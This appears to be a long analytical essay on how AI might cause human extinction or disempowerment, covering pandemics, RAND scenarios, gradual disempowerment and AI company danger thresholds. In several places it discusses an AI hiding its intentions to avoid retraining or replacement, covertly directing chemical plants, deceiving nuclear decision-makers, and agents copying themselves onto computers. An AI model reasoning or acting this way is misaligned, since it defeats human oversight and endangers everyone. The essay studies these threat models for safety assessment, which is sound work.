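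An AI could wait until it no longer needed people, but in the meantime they might discover its intentions, retrain it or replace it with a newer model. If the combined chance of these were 10% a year, the AI would have a 35% chance of avoiding them all for the ten years in Cotra's forecast, but only a 0.5% chance for the 50 years in Lee's. These figures are illustrative and assume that people keep looking. If the AI's good behavior made people trust it more every year, the yearly risk would fall and waiting would become a better plan.

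The AI might not have to do anything during that time, since companies would be building the robots and automated factories for their own reasons. Dependence therefore gives a capable planner a reason to delay, and people may not know when that reason no longer applies. Cotra and Lee discuss finding out by mapping everything AI needs, from mines to power plants, and tracking how many people could disappear without affecting it. Cotra thinks the danger would change considerably once the number of people needed fell to a few thousand, because an AI could then rely on a small group it had coerced or who had willingly sided with it.

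## Could an AI with neither body nor copies still destroy humanity?

An AI with no robots and no copies of itself could still help destroy humanity by using what already exists. A virus reproduces by itself once someone releases it, and armies and chemical plants already have great destructive power. People might also give AI systems control over their future, so no machine would have to seize it. These are the strongest counterexamples to the claim that an AI without bodies, tools or offspring can do only limited harm. But most of them explain mass death much better than human extinction.

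### A weapon that reproduces

Gil treats an engineered pandemic as survivable and associates the risk to our species with machines that reproduce. But a pathogen also reproduces, using human cells instead of factories, so an AI that helped someone make a pathogen wouldn't have to reproduce to pose that risk.

Sotos considers biotechnology the most dangerous peripheral system because so many people can use it. In his model, if several kinds of weapon could end civilisation, almost all the risk comes from the kind that the most people can trigger. He counts only two individuals who could set off a global nuclear catastrophe. He expects more and more people to master biotechnology, because it needs no heavy industry and has wide public support as a source of medicines.

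AI could increase the number of people able to end civilisation by giving less skilled people some of an expert's knowledge. In Sotos's formula, doubling that number halves civilisation's median survival time. The AI needs no tools or goal of its own to do this. A text-only adviser, the second of the six cases, is enough, but somebody still has to want the weapon, make it and release it. An agent connected to an automated laboratory, an example of the third case, could do more of the work itself, though people would still have to supply and maintain the laboratory.

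The number of people who could already do this is very uncertain. Sotos observes that in the dispute over whether scientists created the virus that causes COVID-19, nobody argued that scientists in 2019 were incapable of it. At most, this is evidence that some teams could have made a virus of that kind. By Sotos's count, COVID-19 killed four million people in 18 months, about 0.05% of humanity. A disease that ended civilisation would have to be far worse, and the dispute doesn't show how many people could produce one.

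### What AI added in the laboratory

The best public evidence on how much AI helps comes from a randomised trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks working alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Seventy-seven of them could use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

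Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance alone would often produce a difference this large (P = 0.759). But with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its results are compatible with AI users being anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times as likely to finish as the others.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks to get a more precise estimate, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further before failing, and did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked.

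Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those who didn't have it became more convinced that it would have helped.

These results somewhat support the argument about tools, because an AI that can only give advice in text is limited to what the person it advises can do in a laboratory. AI models were already outperforming experts on written biology tests, but their knowledge did not give beginners practical laboratory skills, and the models also made mistakes that beginners couldn't spot.

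The trial is much weaker evidence about the people Sotos worries about, who already understand genetics. AI might help them more than it helps beginners, because they would recognise its mistakes, or less, because they already know most of what it could tell them. If AI multiplied the number of people able to end civilisation by 1.4, Sotos's median of 231 years would fall to roughly 160, and if it multiplied that number by 2.6, the median would fall below 90. The trial did not measure this multiplier, since its tasks stopped far short of a weapon. It also used models from mid-2025, and better ones have appeared since, so its results don't set an upper limit on how much AI can help now.

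### Killing almost everyone

Even a successful attack would have to kill an extraordinary share of humanity to cause extinction. Suppose a disease infects a share a of the world's N people and kills a share f of those it infects. If nobody dies of anything else, the number of survivors is

N × (1 − a × f).

The table applies this to a population of eight billion.

| Share of people infected | Share of infected people who die | Survivors |
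|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100% | 400 million |
| 99.9% | 100% | 8 million |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 1.6 million |
| 100% | 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 100% | 8,000 |

Sotos mentions a geneticist who thought in 2014 that a billion dollars would enable someone with his training to kill 95% of humanity. This is one person's guess, reported second-hand. But even if he was right, about as many people would survive as were alive in the late Middle Ages. In the last row, the disease misses only one person in a million, and that still leaves more than the few thousand survivors that the RAND team thought could eventually revive the species.

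Vermeer writes in Scientific American that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could help it spread quickly around the world. The team found that the main obstacle would be reaching communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening. These communities would also be better able to recover than the same number of people scattered across empty cities, because they would still have their tools, their skills and one another.

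To destroy humanity, an AI would also have to find and kill these people, which a pathogen can't do for it. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) says the RAND report concludes that this would require human help or generally capable robots. The AI would also have to keep running after its maintainers had died. So even if a pathogen reproduces in the AI's place, the AI would still lack the tools it needs. The RAND team still did not rule this scenario out.

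Survivors might still die out later without anyone hunting them. According to the RAND report, a small population in a collapsed society would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, notes that the Earth has been through cataclysms that might wipe out humans if they happened now. Suppose, for illustration, that the survivors had a 0.1% chance of dying out each year. Their total risk would be about 10% if they took a century to recover, and about 63% if they took a thousand years.

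Preparing for a pandemic therefore reduces the risk of extinction as well as the number of deaths. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which reports on RAND exercises, recommends better biological surveillance and early-warning systems. Earlier warning would give more communities time to isolate themselves, whether or not an AI had helped to make the disease.

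### Borrowed weapons and factories

The RAND team hypothesized that nobody could describe a conclusive way for AI to cause extinction. It tested this hypothesis against nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, which people often call existential dangers. The team asked whether an AI could use each of them to kill everyone and did not consider whether it would want to.

According to The Sociable, the report describes three ways AI could cause a nuclear war. A government might build AI into its decisions about nuclear weapons. An AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, for example with false messages about an enemy or manipulated technical data. Or it might gain unauthorised control of the weapons through their computer systems. An AI adviser that can only produce text could deceive people with messages if they believed it. To manipulate data or take control of the weapons,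 an AI would need software tools, but not robots or copies of itself. If it could launch the weapons itself, nobody would have to take part in the attack, although people would have built the weapons and connected them to computers.

Giving an AI more tools would make a nuclear war more likely but wouldn't make it an extinction event. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The size of the arsenal limits the damage, however clever or well equipped the AI is.

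The team came closest to disproving its hypothesis when it considered climate change. It thinks people could survive ordinary global warming, if necessary by moving to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tons of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce every year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat", though it also says AI's part in it is unclear.

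Unlike a disease, the heat would reach isolated communities without anyone having to find them. For this scenario, the report lists only three things an AI would need: the objective of causing extinction, the ability to organise large-scale chemical manufacturing, and the ability to hide its intentions, its actions and their effects. The list leaves out one of the team's four general conditions, the ability to operate without human maintainers. That makes sense, because gas already in the air would keep warming the planet after the AI stopped working. An AI that couldn't keep running without people could therefore still, in principle, cause human extinction.

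Producing that much gas would be very hard to hide. If the AI needed 300 million tons within ten years, it would take 300 chemical plants, each making 100,000 tons a year. An agent with software tools might run the companies that owned them, but thousands of people would have to build and operate the plants without working out what the gas was for, and scientists who monitor the atmosphere would have to miss it too. The scenario shows that an AI would not need a body to cause extinction, but it is far from showing that an AI without one could do it.

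### Where RAND's conditions leave the argument

The team's four conditions partly support the argument about tools, because an AI needs control of key physical systems. In the pandemic scenario, it also needs a way to keep acting after people stop maintaining it.

But the conditions also include winning people's help, which the report treats as an alternative to capable robots. An AI without a body could therefore meet the requirement for physical action by relying on people, at least at first. None of the four conditions involves self-copying, which would help an AI meet them only indirectly, by making it harder to switch off.

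The report also says that extinction would not be plausible in any of the three scenarios unless an actor intended it. An AI adviser could contribute to a disaster without intending one, by giving good answers to a terrorist who does. But very few people want literally everyone to die, including themselves, and someone who wanted only mass death would have no reason to hunt down the last survivors.

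*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), a reply by the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an advanced AI need not limit itself to the three methods the RAND team examined. That is right, so the study cannot put an upper limit on the danger. But suggesting a fourth method without naming it is not evidence that an AI could cause extinction. One reader of the reply asked for a concrete example, arguing that even a superhuman AI would have only a limited set of tools for causing mass extinction. The RAND team accepts that an attacker could combine methods, which would make each of them less demanding.

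### Control first, extinction later

The Observatory's better objection is that an AI wouldn't have to start by killing everyone. It could take control with far fewer deaths and then take as long as it liked to decide what to do with people. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which led the Netherlands to surrender after killing about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million. The same share of the world's population today would be about a million people.

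Control requires more than the comparison suggests. German troops were already fighting inside the Netherlands when the bombs fell, and they then occupied the country for five years. The bombing persuaded people to surrender to an army that could carry out further threats and enforce its orders. An AI with no bodies would need human soldiers and police to do the same. It might hire or persuade them, as the Observatory suggests, but they would have to keep obeying after everyone knew the AI was giving the orders. This route requires at least an agent with software tools and many human collaborators. Robots that could replace the collaborators would make it much easier.

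Another reader complained that the Observatory was changing the subject, since RAND had deliberately studied only extinction. That is a fair defence of RAND, but permanent disempowerment also threatens the whole species, and people living under an AI that had disempowered them would have little protection if it later found a reason to get rid of them.

### Power that people hand over

People could also lose control without anyone attacking them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve human interests both because people deliberately influence them, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't function without human work. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI does all of this better and more cheaply,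 these systems will no longer need people, and people's deliberate influence over them will weaken.

People could gradually lose control to AI even if no AI seeks power. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to one that lets AI make them faster, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals for the same reason. Each decision to give AI a little more control can be sensible for whoever makes it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that comes from many systems and has no single defining event.

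Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people may be rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share of income that goes to people falls from 100% to 20%. People then have twice as much income as before but no longer control four fifths of all spending. If their share fell to 5%, their income would be half of what it was.

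Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet even their basic needs. Machines might outbid them for land and energy, or the economy might stop maintaining supply chains that only humans use. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to extinction. They describe that last step in less detail than the earlier ones, and the RAND team's point about small surviving populations applies here too. People who couldn't afford anything the machines produced might still grow food if they had land.

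The closest historical evidence Kulveit and colleagues have is the rentier state, a country whose government lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens' taxes. Such governments can often ignore their people. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government that no longer needs its citizens' money may still answer to them. Even the most repressive oil state also needs human soldiers and officials. Nobody has yet seen a state that can do without them, which is why Kulveit and colleagues worry about one and why their prediction is hard to test.

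Advisers and agents with software tools, the second and third cases, could take over most decisions and much office work. They wouldn't need to copy themselves, but their owners would have to run a great many copies. They could not replace the manual workers and police officers who can still refuse to obey. The absolute version therefore also needs machines that do physical work, which brings it close to the fifth or sixth case, whether or not the machines look human. People have to take part throughout the early stages, because they hand over the decisions, but none of them has to want the result.

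### Would people resist?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes the most detailed criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Jedlička objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. In these scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe and hardly anyone fights back. Disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to get rules on AI.

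The early examples also show that such resistance can fail. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and factories went on replacing handweavers. He expects people threatened by AI to be better organised, because many of them are highly skilled professionals. But he also expects AI to gain supporters among people whose jobs or companies depend on it. Others may become attached to AI companions and oppose restrictions on them.

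People may also resist before the worst has happened. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. If enough people expect AI to make them powerless, they may restrict it early, which would help prevent the outcome they expected. He calls a sudden social upheaval caused by the expectation of advanced AI a "social singularity". Such an upheaval could itself be violent.

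Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism, the objection that governments, markets and public opinion would keep one another in check. They reply that these can just as easily influence one another in harmful ways. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent money for decades to influence politicians and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one area can also move it to another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would be less poor but would depend entirely on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance might let states stop protests before they grew large enough to matter.

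They are more persuasive about how people could lose influence than about why the loss would be worldwide and permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki treat losing influence and losing every realistic way of regaining it as separate steps, each needing its own evidence. Jedlička argues that the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions that they are unlikely to develop in the same way. If even one large country kept people in charge, it could show others how to do it.

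That would work only if such a country could compete with rivals that had automated more. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would eventually force it to automate too or displace it, but this depends on how large an advantage countries gain by removing people. If human oversight costs a country 1% of its output, it can probably afford to keep it. If oversight halves its growth rate, the country could fall far behind within a few decades. After 30 years, a country growing at 4% a year would be about 1.8 times as rich as one that started level and grew at 2%. At 20% and 10%, it would be more than 13 times as rich.

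Resistance within a country also depends on timing. Strikes and protests are most effective while employers and governments still need people, but most people may have little to complain about then. By the time many of them have lost their income, they may no longer be able to halt anything by refusing to work.

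## Do reproduction and tool access make a good danger scale?

Scientists, governments and AI companies have built more detailed danger scales than Gil's two levels. Several early scales treated self-copying as a line that no AI should cross, or at least as a reason for stricter safeguards. The leading companies now give self-copying less weight and pay more attention to whether AI can speed up AI research.

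### Red lines

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed on a list of red lines for AI, one of which was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Ministers at the AI summit in Seoul that May named replication without human approval among the abilities that could pose severe risks, but didn't forbid it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, takes a similar approach. Companies that sign it must assess the risk of losing control of a model, and must consider both self-replication and tool use when they do.

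On a literal reading, some open-weight models crossed the Beijing line in 2026, when they broke into poorly protected computers and started copies of themselves. Researchers had told the models to do this, but the line concerns what a system is able to do, and the models did it without help. If a system can cross a red line with no visible change in the danger to humanity, the line is a poor measure of that danger, though it may still be a useful warning.

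Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses red lines for intolerable risks and yellow lines as early warnings. A model below both is in the green zone, and its developer can deploy it routinely with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, its developer must suspend development or deployment. To work out how a threat could arise, the lab considers the model's deployment environment, the source of the threat and the ability that makes it possible.

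The lab tested 18 models in 2025 and found none in the red zone. Most were in the green zone for self-replication, with a few reasoning models in the yellow zone, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. A scale based only on self-replication would have rated most of these models suitable for routine use, even though the lab was already concerned about their influence on people.

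### What the companies changed

Some commentators say that Anthropic and OpenAI have downgraded self-copying. Anthropic's own documents confirm this, but OpenAI's change is harder to classify.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, treated the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company replaced this trigger with a checkpoint that would lead only to further tests and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company had wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats, but had come to believe that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not require the stricter safeguards.

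Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines the checkpoint as the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. The company thought this skill might be a precursor to systems that earn money and use it to run copies of themselves in large operations that are hard to shut down. It therefore measured general software skill instead of replication itself.

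An online commentary, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, describes an earlier test of this kind, which had five tasks. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, so a model with only a 7% chance per attempt would pass slightly more often than not. The commentary concludes that Anthropic never clearly broke with its original policy, but it questions whether the five tasks were a good test of the original replication threshold.

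The version of the policy that took effect in July 2026 has four thresholds, and self-copying isn't one of them. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers AI that automates or greatly speeds up research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests for this fourth threshold only in AI research. It will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation.

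Gil's first breakthrough combines AI that develops its own successors with AI that copies itself. Anthropic has a threshold only for AI that develops its own successors. This makes sense if the main danger comes from more capable successors, since an exact copy is no more capable than the original.

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from late 2023, graded four kinds of risk from low to critical: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy, which included self-copying. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025 reduced the main list to three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists autonomous replication as a "research category", an area that could pose severe risks but doesn't yet meet the criteria for tracking.

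According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. The Decoder describes OpenAI's research categories as areas that are poorly understood or lack good tests. A severe risk could therefore stay off the main list because nobody knows how to measure it, so replication's absence from that list doesn't mean OpenAI found it harmless.

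Fortune (2025) reported that several experts had praised OpenAI for putting more emphasis on emerging threats such as replication. The new framework does list replication separately, but as a research category, which leads to more study, rather than a tracked category, which comes with established safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that it is a mistake to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail", especially when the threat is autonomous replication. The objection is partly right, because people are least likely to foresee the moves of a system that plans better than they do. But a company can't design or test a safeguard without some idea of what it is meant to prevent.

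OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through other rules, including limits on political campaigning. This matters for any scale that measures danger by tools, because persuasion is the main way an AI without tools could affect the world. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* does have risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, two of the risks that the European code requires companies to assess.

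Google DeepMind made a similar change. Its first framework, in May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 revision replaced this with a threshold for models that might reason and act covertly well enough to undermine human control.

### Why one formula does not fit every route

Sienicki and Sienicki list five properties that could help an AI system cause a catastrophe by itself: capability, autonomy, access to some channel of influence, persistence (how long its activity continues) and strategic competence (how well it deals with people and systems that respond to it). Weak safeguards are a further condition. The list applies only to the autonomous route, in which the system departs from what its makers intended. Even then, a system need not have every property, since a single short action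 could do lasting harm.

Other routes have shorter lists, because people supply some of what the machine lacks.

| Route | Properties of the system | Conditions around it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous misalignment | Capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence, misaligned behaviour | Weak safeguards |
| Misuse | Capability, access | A harmful user, weak safeguards |
| Organisational failure | Capability, access | A vulnerable organisation, weak safeguards |
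| Competitive deployment | Capability, access | Pressure to deploy, weak safeguards |

Self-copying is on none of these lists, though it could make a system more persistent. Access is on all four, which seems to support using it as a scale, but Sienicki and Sienicki define access broadly enough to include a person who acts on what the system writes. By their definition, the text-only adviser has access even though it has no tools.

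Sienicki and Sienicki reject a danger scale that rates each property from 0 to 1 and multiplies the ratings, unless there is a specific reason why the route to harm being assessed needs every property. On such a scale, a system rated 0 for persistence and 0.9 for everything else would score 0, the same as a sealed computer that nobody uses. Yet that system might help someone start a pandemic in one conversation and never run again.

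They illustrate an alternative with a formula for each route:

score = σ(b₀ + Σ bᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

Each z is the rating of one property. The weights bᵢ determine how much each property matters by itself, and the weights bᵢⱼ determine how much the two properties in each pair reinforce each other. If one rating is zero, its terms disappear but the others remain. Nobody has estimated the weights, so the formula can't predict anything. It also never gives exactly zero, which is wrong for the sealed computer. Sienicki and Sienicki would require anyone who claims that an outcome is impossible to justify that claim separately.

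### Two routes, one of which needs copies

The absence of a property sets a limit on the danger only if every route to disaster needs that property. Suppose that an AI could cause a species-level disaster by either of two independent routes. Route A requires copies that survive a shutdown, and route B doesn't. If a and b are the chances of a disaster by each route, the total risk is

1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b).

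Making self-copying impossible reduces a to zero and leaves b unchanged. The benefit depends on how much of the total came from route A, as these invented figures show.

| Risk by route A | Risk by route B | Total risk | Risk without self-copying | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 100% |
| 4% | 1% | 4.96% | 1% | 80% |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.94% | 2.5% | 49% |
| 1% | 4% | 4.96% | 4% | 19% |

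It would be right to call an AI safe because it can't copy itself only in the first row. In the last row, even a perfectly effective ban on self-copying would leave four fifths of the risk.

Even these reductions are too optimistic if the same attacker can choose between the routes. Suppose a hostile AI makes one attempt, which would succeed 5% of the time with copies (route A) and 4% of the time without them (route B). It would choose route A, so all of the risk would come from that route. Preventing self-copying would make it switch to route B, which would reduce the risk only to 4%. Someone who studied only the AI's preferred plan would wrongly expect this to eliminate the risk.

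The routes described in earlier sections differ in what they require.

| Route | Must the AI have its own tools? | Must it copy itself? |
|---|---|---|
| An adviser helps a terrorist make a pathogen | No | No |
| An AI secretly directs chemical plants that overheat the planet | Yes, software | No |
| People gradually hand over control | Yes for most of the later stages | No, because its owners run the copies |
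| An AI survives a worldwide shutdown and rebuilds its power | Yes | Yes |
| A machine economy outlives humanity | Yes, including robots and factories | Yes, and it must also build its own hardware |

More of these routes require tools than require self-copying, so tool access is a better scale than reproduction. But counting routes doesn't measure risk, because some are far more likely than others and not all of them lead to extinction.

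### A ladder has too few steps

AI systems don't acquire properties in a fixed order, so they fit poorly on a danger scale, where each level usually includes everything below it. Claude Opus 4 broke into every computer in Palisade's tests but almost never managed to install a working copy, whereas the models in the Fudan study installed copies without having to break into anything.

Six properties that a system either has or lacks can occur in 64 combinations. A scale that adds one property at each level covers only seven of them. If a system has the first and fifth properties but not the ones in between, raters have to place it too low or too high.

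Anthropic had a similar problem when it sorted AI dangers into levels. Its early policy required tests for the next safety level to be ready by the time it built a model at the current one. It dropped this commitment in March 2025, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It now considers each threshold separately, which is harder to communicate than a single number but avoids forcing unrelated dangers into one sequence.

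Having one of these properties can also help a system gain another. An agent that can earn money can rent a server, and one that can write persuasive messages may get someone to give it a password. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained access partly because there were so many of them. A system may therefore be able to acquire a property it lacks, and a rating that ignores this is too low.

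Operators also change a system's access. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that an agent gains important access its safety assessment didn't cover, either because an operator grants it or because the agent finds it. The chance of this happening within a year is about 31%. These figures are only illustrative, but because access can change after an assessment, a rating needs a date and a description of the setup.

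Anthropic's policy deals with part of this problem. It sets "capability or usage" thresholds, so a model can cross one when people start to rely on it more or give it access to sensitive assets, even if the model itself is unchanged. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. But between reports, a public release requires an additional analysis only if the new model is significantly more capable than those already assessed, so connecting an existing public model to new tools wouldn't by itself require one.

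### Systems that are dangerous together

Most ratings apply to one model at a time. Shanghai AI Lab also tested whether several agents would cooperate in fraud, but it didn't assign this a zone because it considers collusion a systemic risk that can't be assessed from a model's capability alone. The July attack on Hugging Face, in which agents pooled their findings, was the same kind of problem on a larger scale.

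Gradual disempowerment is harder still to place on such a scale. Each AI system could be well below every threshold while together they took over most of the decisions people used to make. If a thousand systems share one model, rating each of them separately as "low" could miss a fault that affects them all at once.

Several companies can likewise create a risk that none of them controls. Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on all developers, and that the world might be less safe if careful ones stopped while careless ones carried on. It promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This may be a reasonable response to competition, but it means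 that crossing a threshold doesn't always make a company stop.

Companies also have to recognise when a model has crossed a danger threshold. After the July attack, experts told Fortune that OpenAI's models might already have entered a category that the company's own policy treated as exceptionally dangerous (Nolan, 2026).

### Watching what can be seen

The case for a scale based on access is mainly practical. Nobody can see an AI's intentions directly, and its abilities are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It is much easier to check whether a model has an internet connection or permission to change a database.

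Operators can also restrict access without understanding or retraining the model. OpenAI responded to the July attack by tightening its sandboxes, network access and permissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company was preparing another version of its framework, so its treatment of replication may change again. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of an agent that can read a database but not alter it. This restriction is certain to remove one kind of harm, whatever the agent's goals. The agent might still influence people who read its output or pass instructions to a system with broader permissions.

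This works better for access the operator grants than for access the agent acquires. Detecting acquired access requires testing the barriers and monitoring the agent, as well as checking its list of permissions. Restrictions also make an agent less useful, so competition gives companies a reason to relax them.

Self-copying is more useful as an alarm than as a measure of how much harm an AI could do, because there are few innocent explanations for an agent copying itself onto a computer without permission. Suppose that one agent in 1,000 is trying to escape human control and that half of these make unauthorised copies, while one in 10,000 of the other agents does so by mistake. There is then about an 83% chance that an agent that makes an unauthorised copy is trying to escape.

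The absence of copies is much less informative. In the same example, the chance that an agent is trying to escape falls only from 0.1% to 0.05% if it makes no unauthorised copy. A company that acted on this would tighten its controls as soon as it found a copy, but wouldn't relax them just because it hadn't found one.
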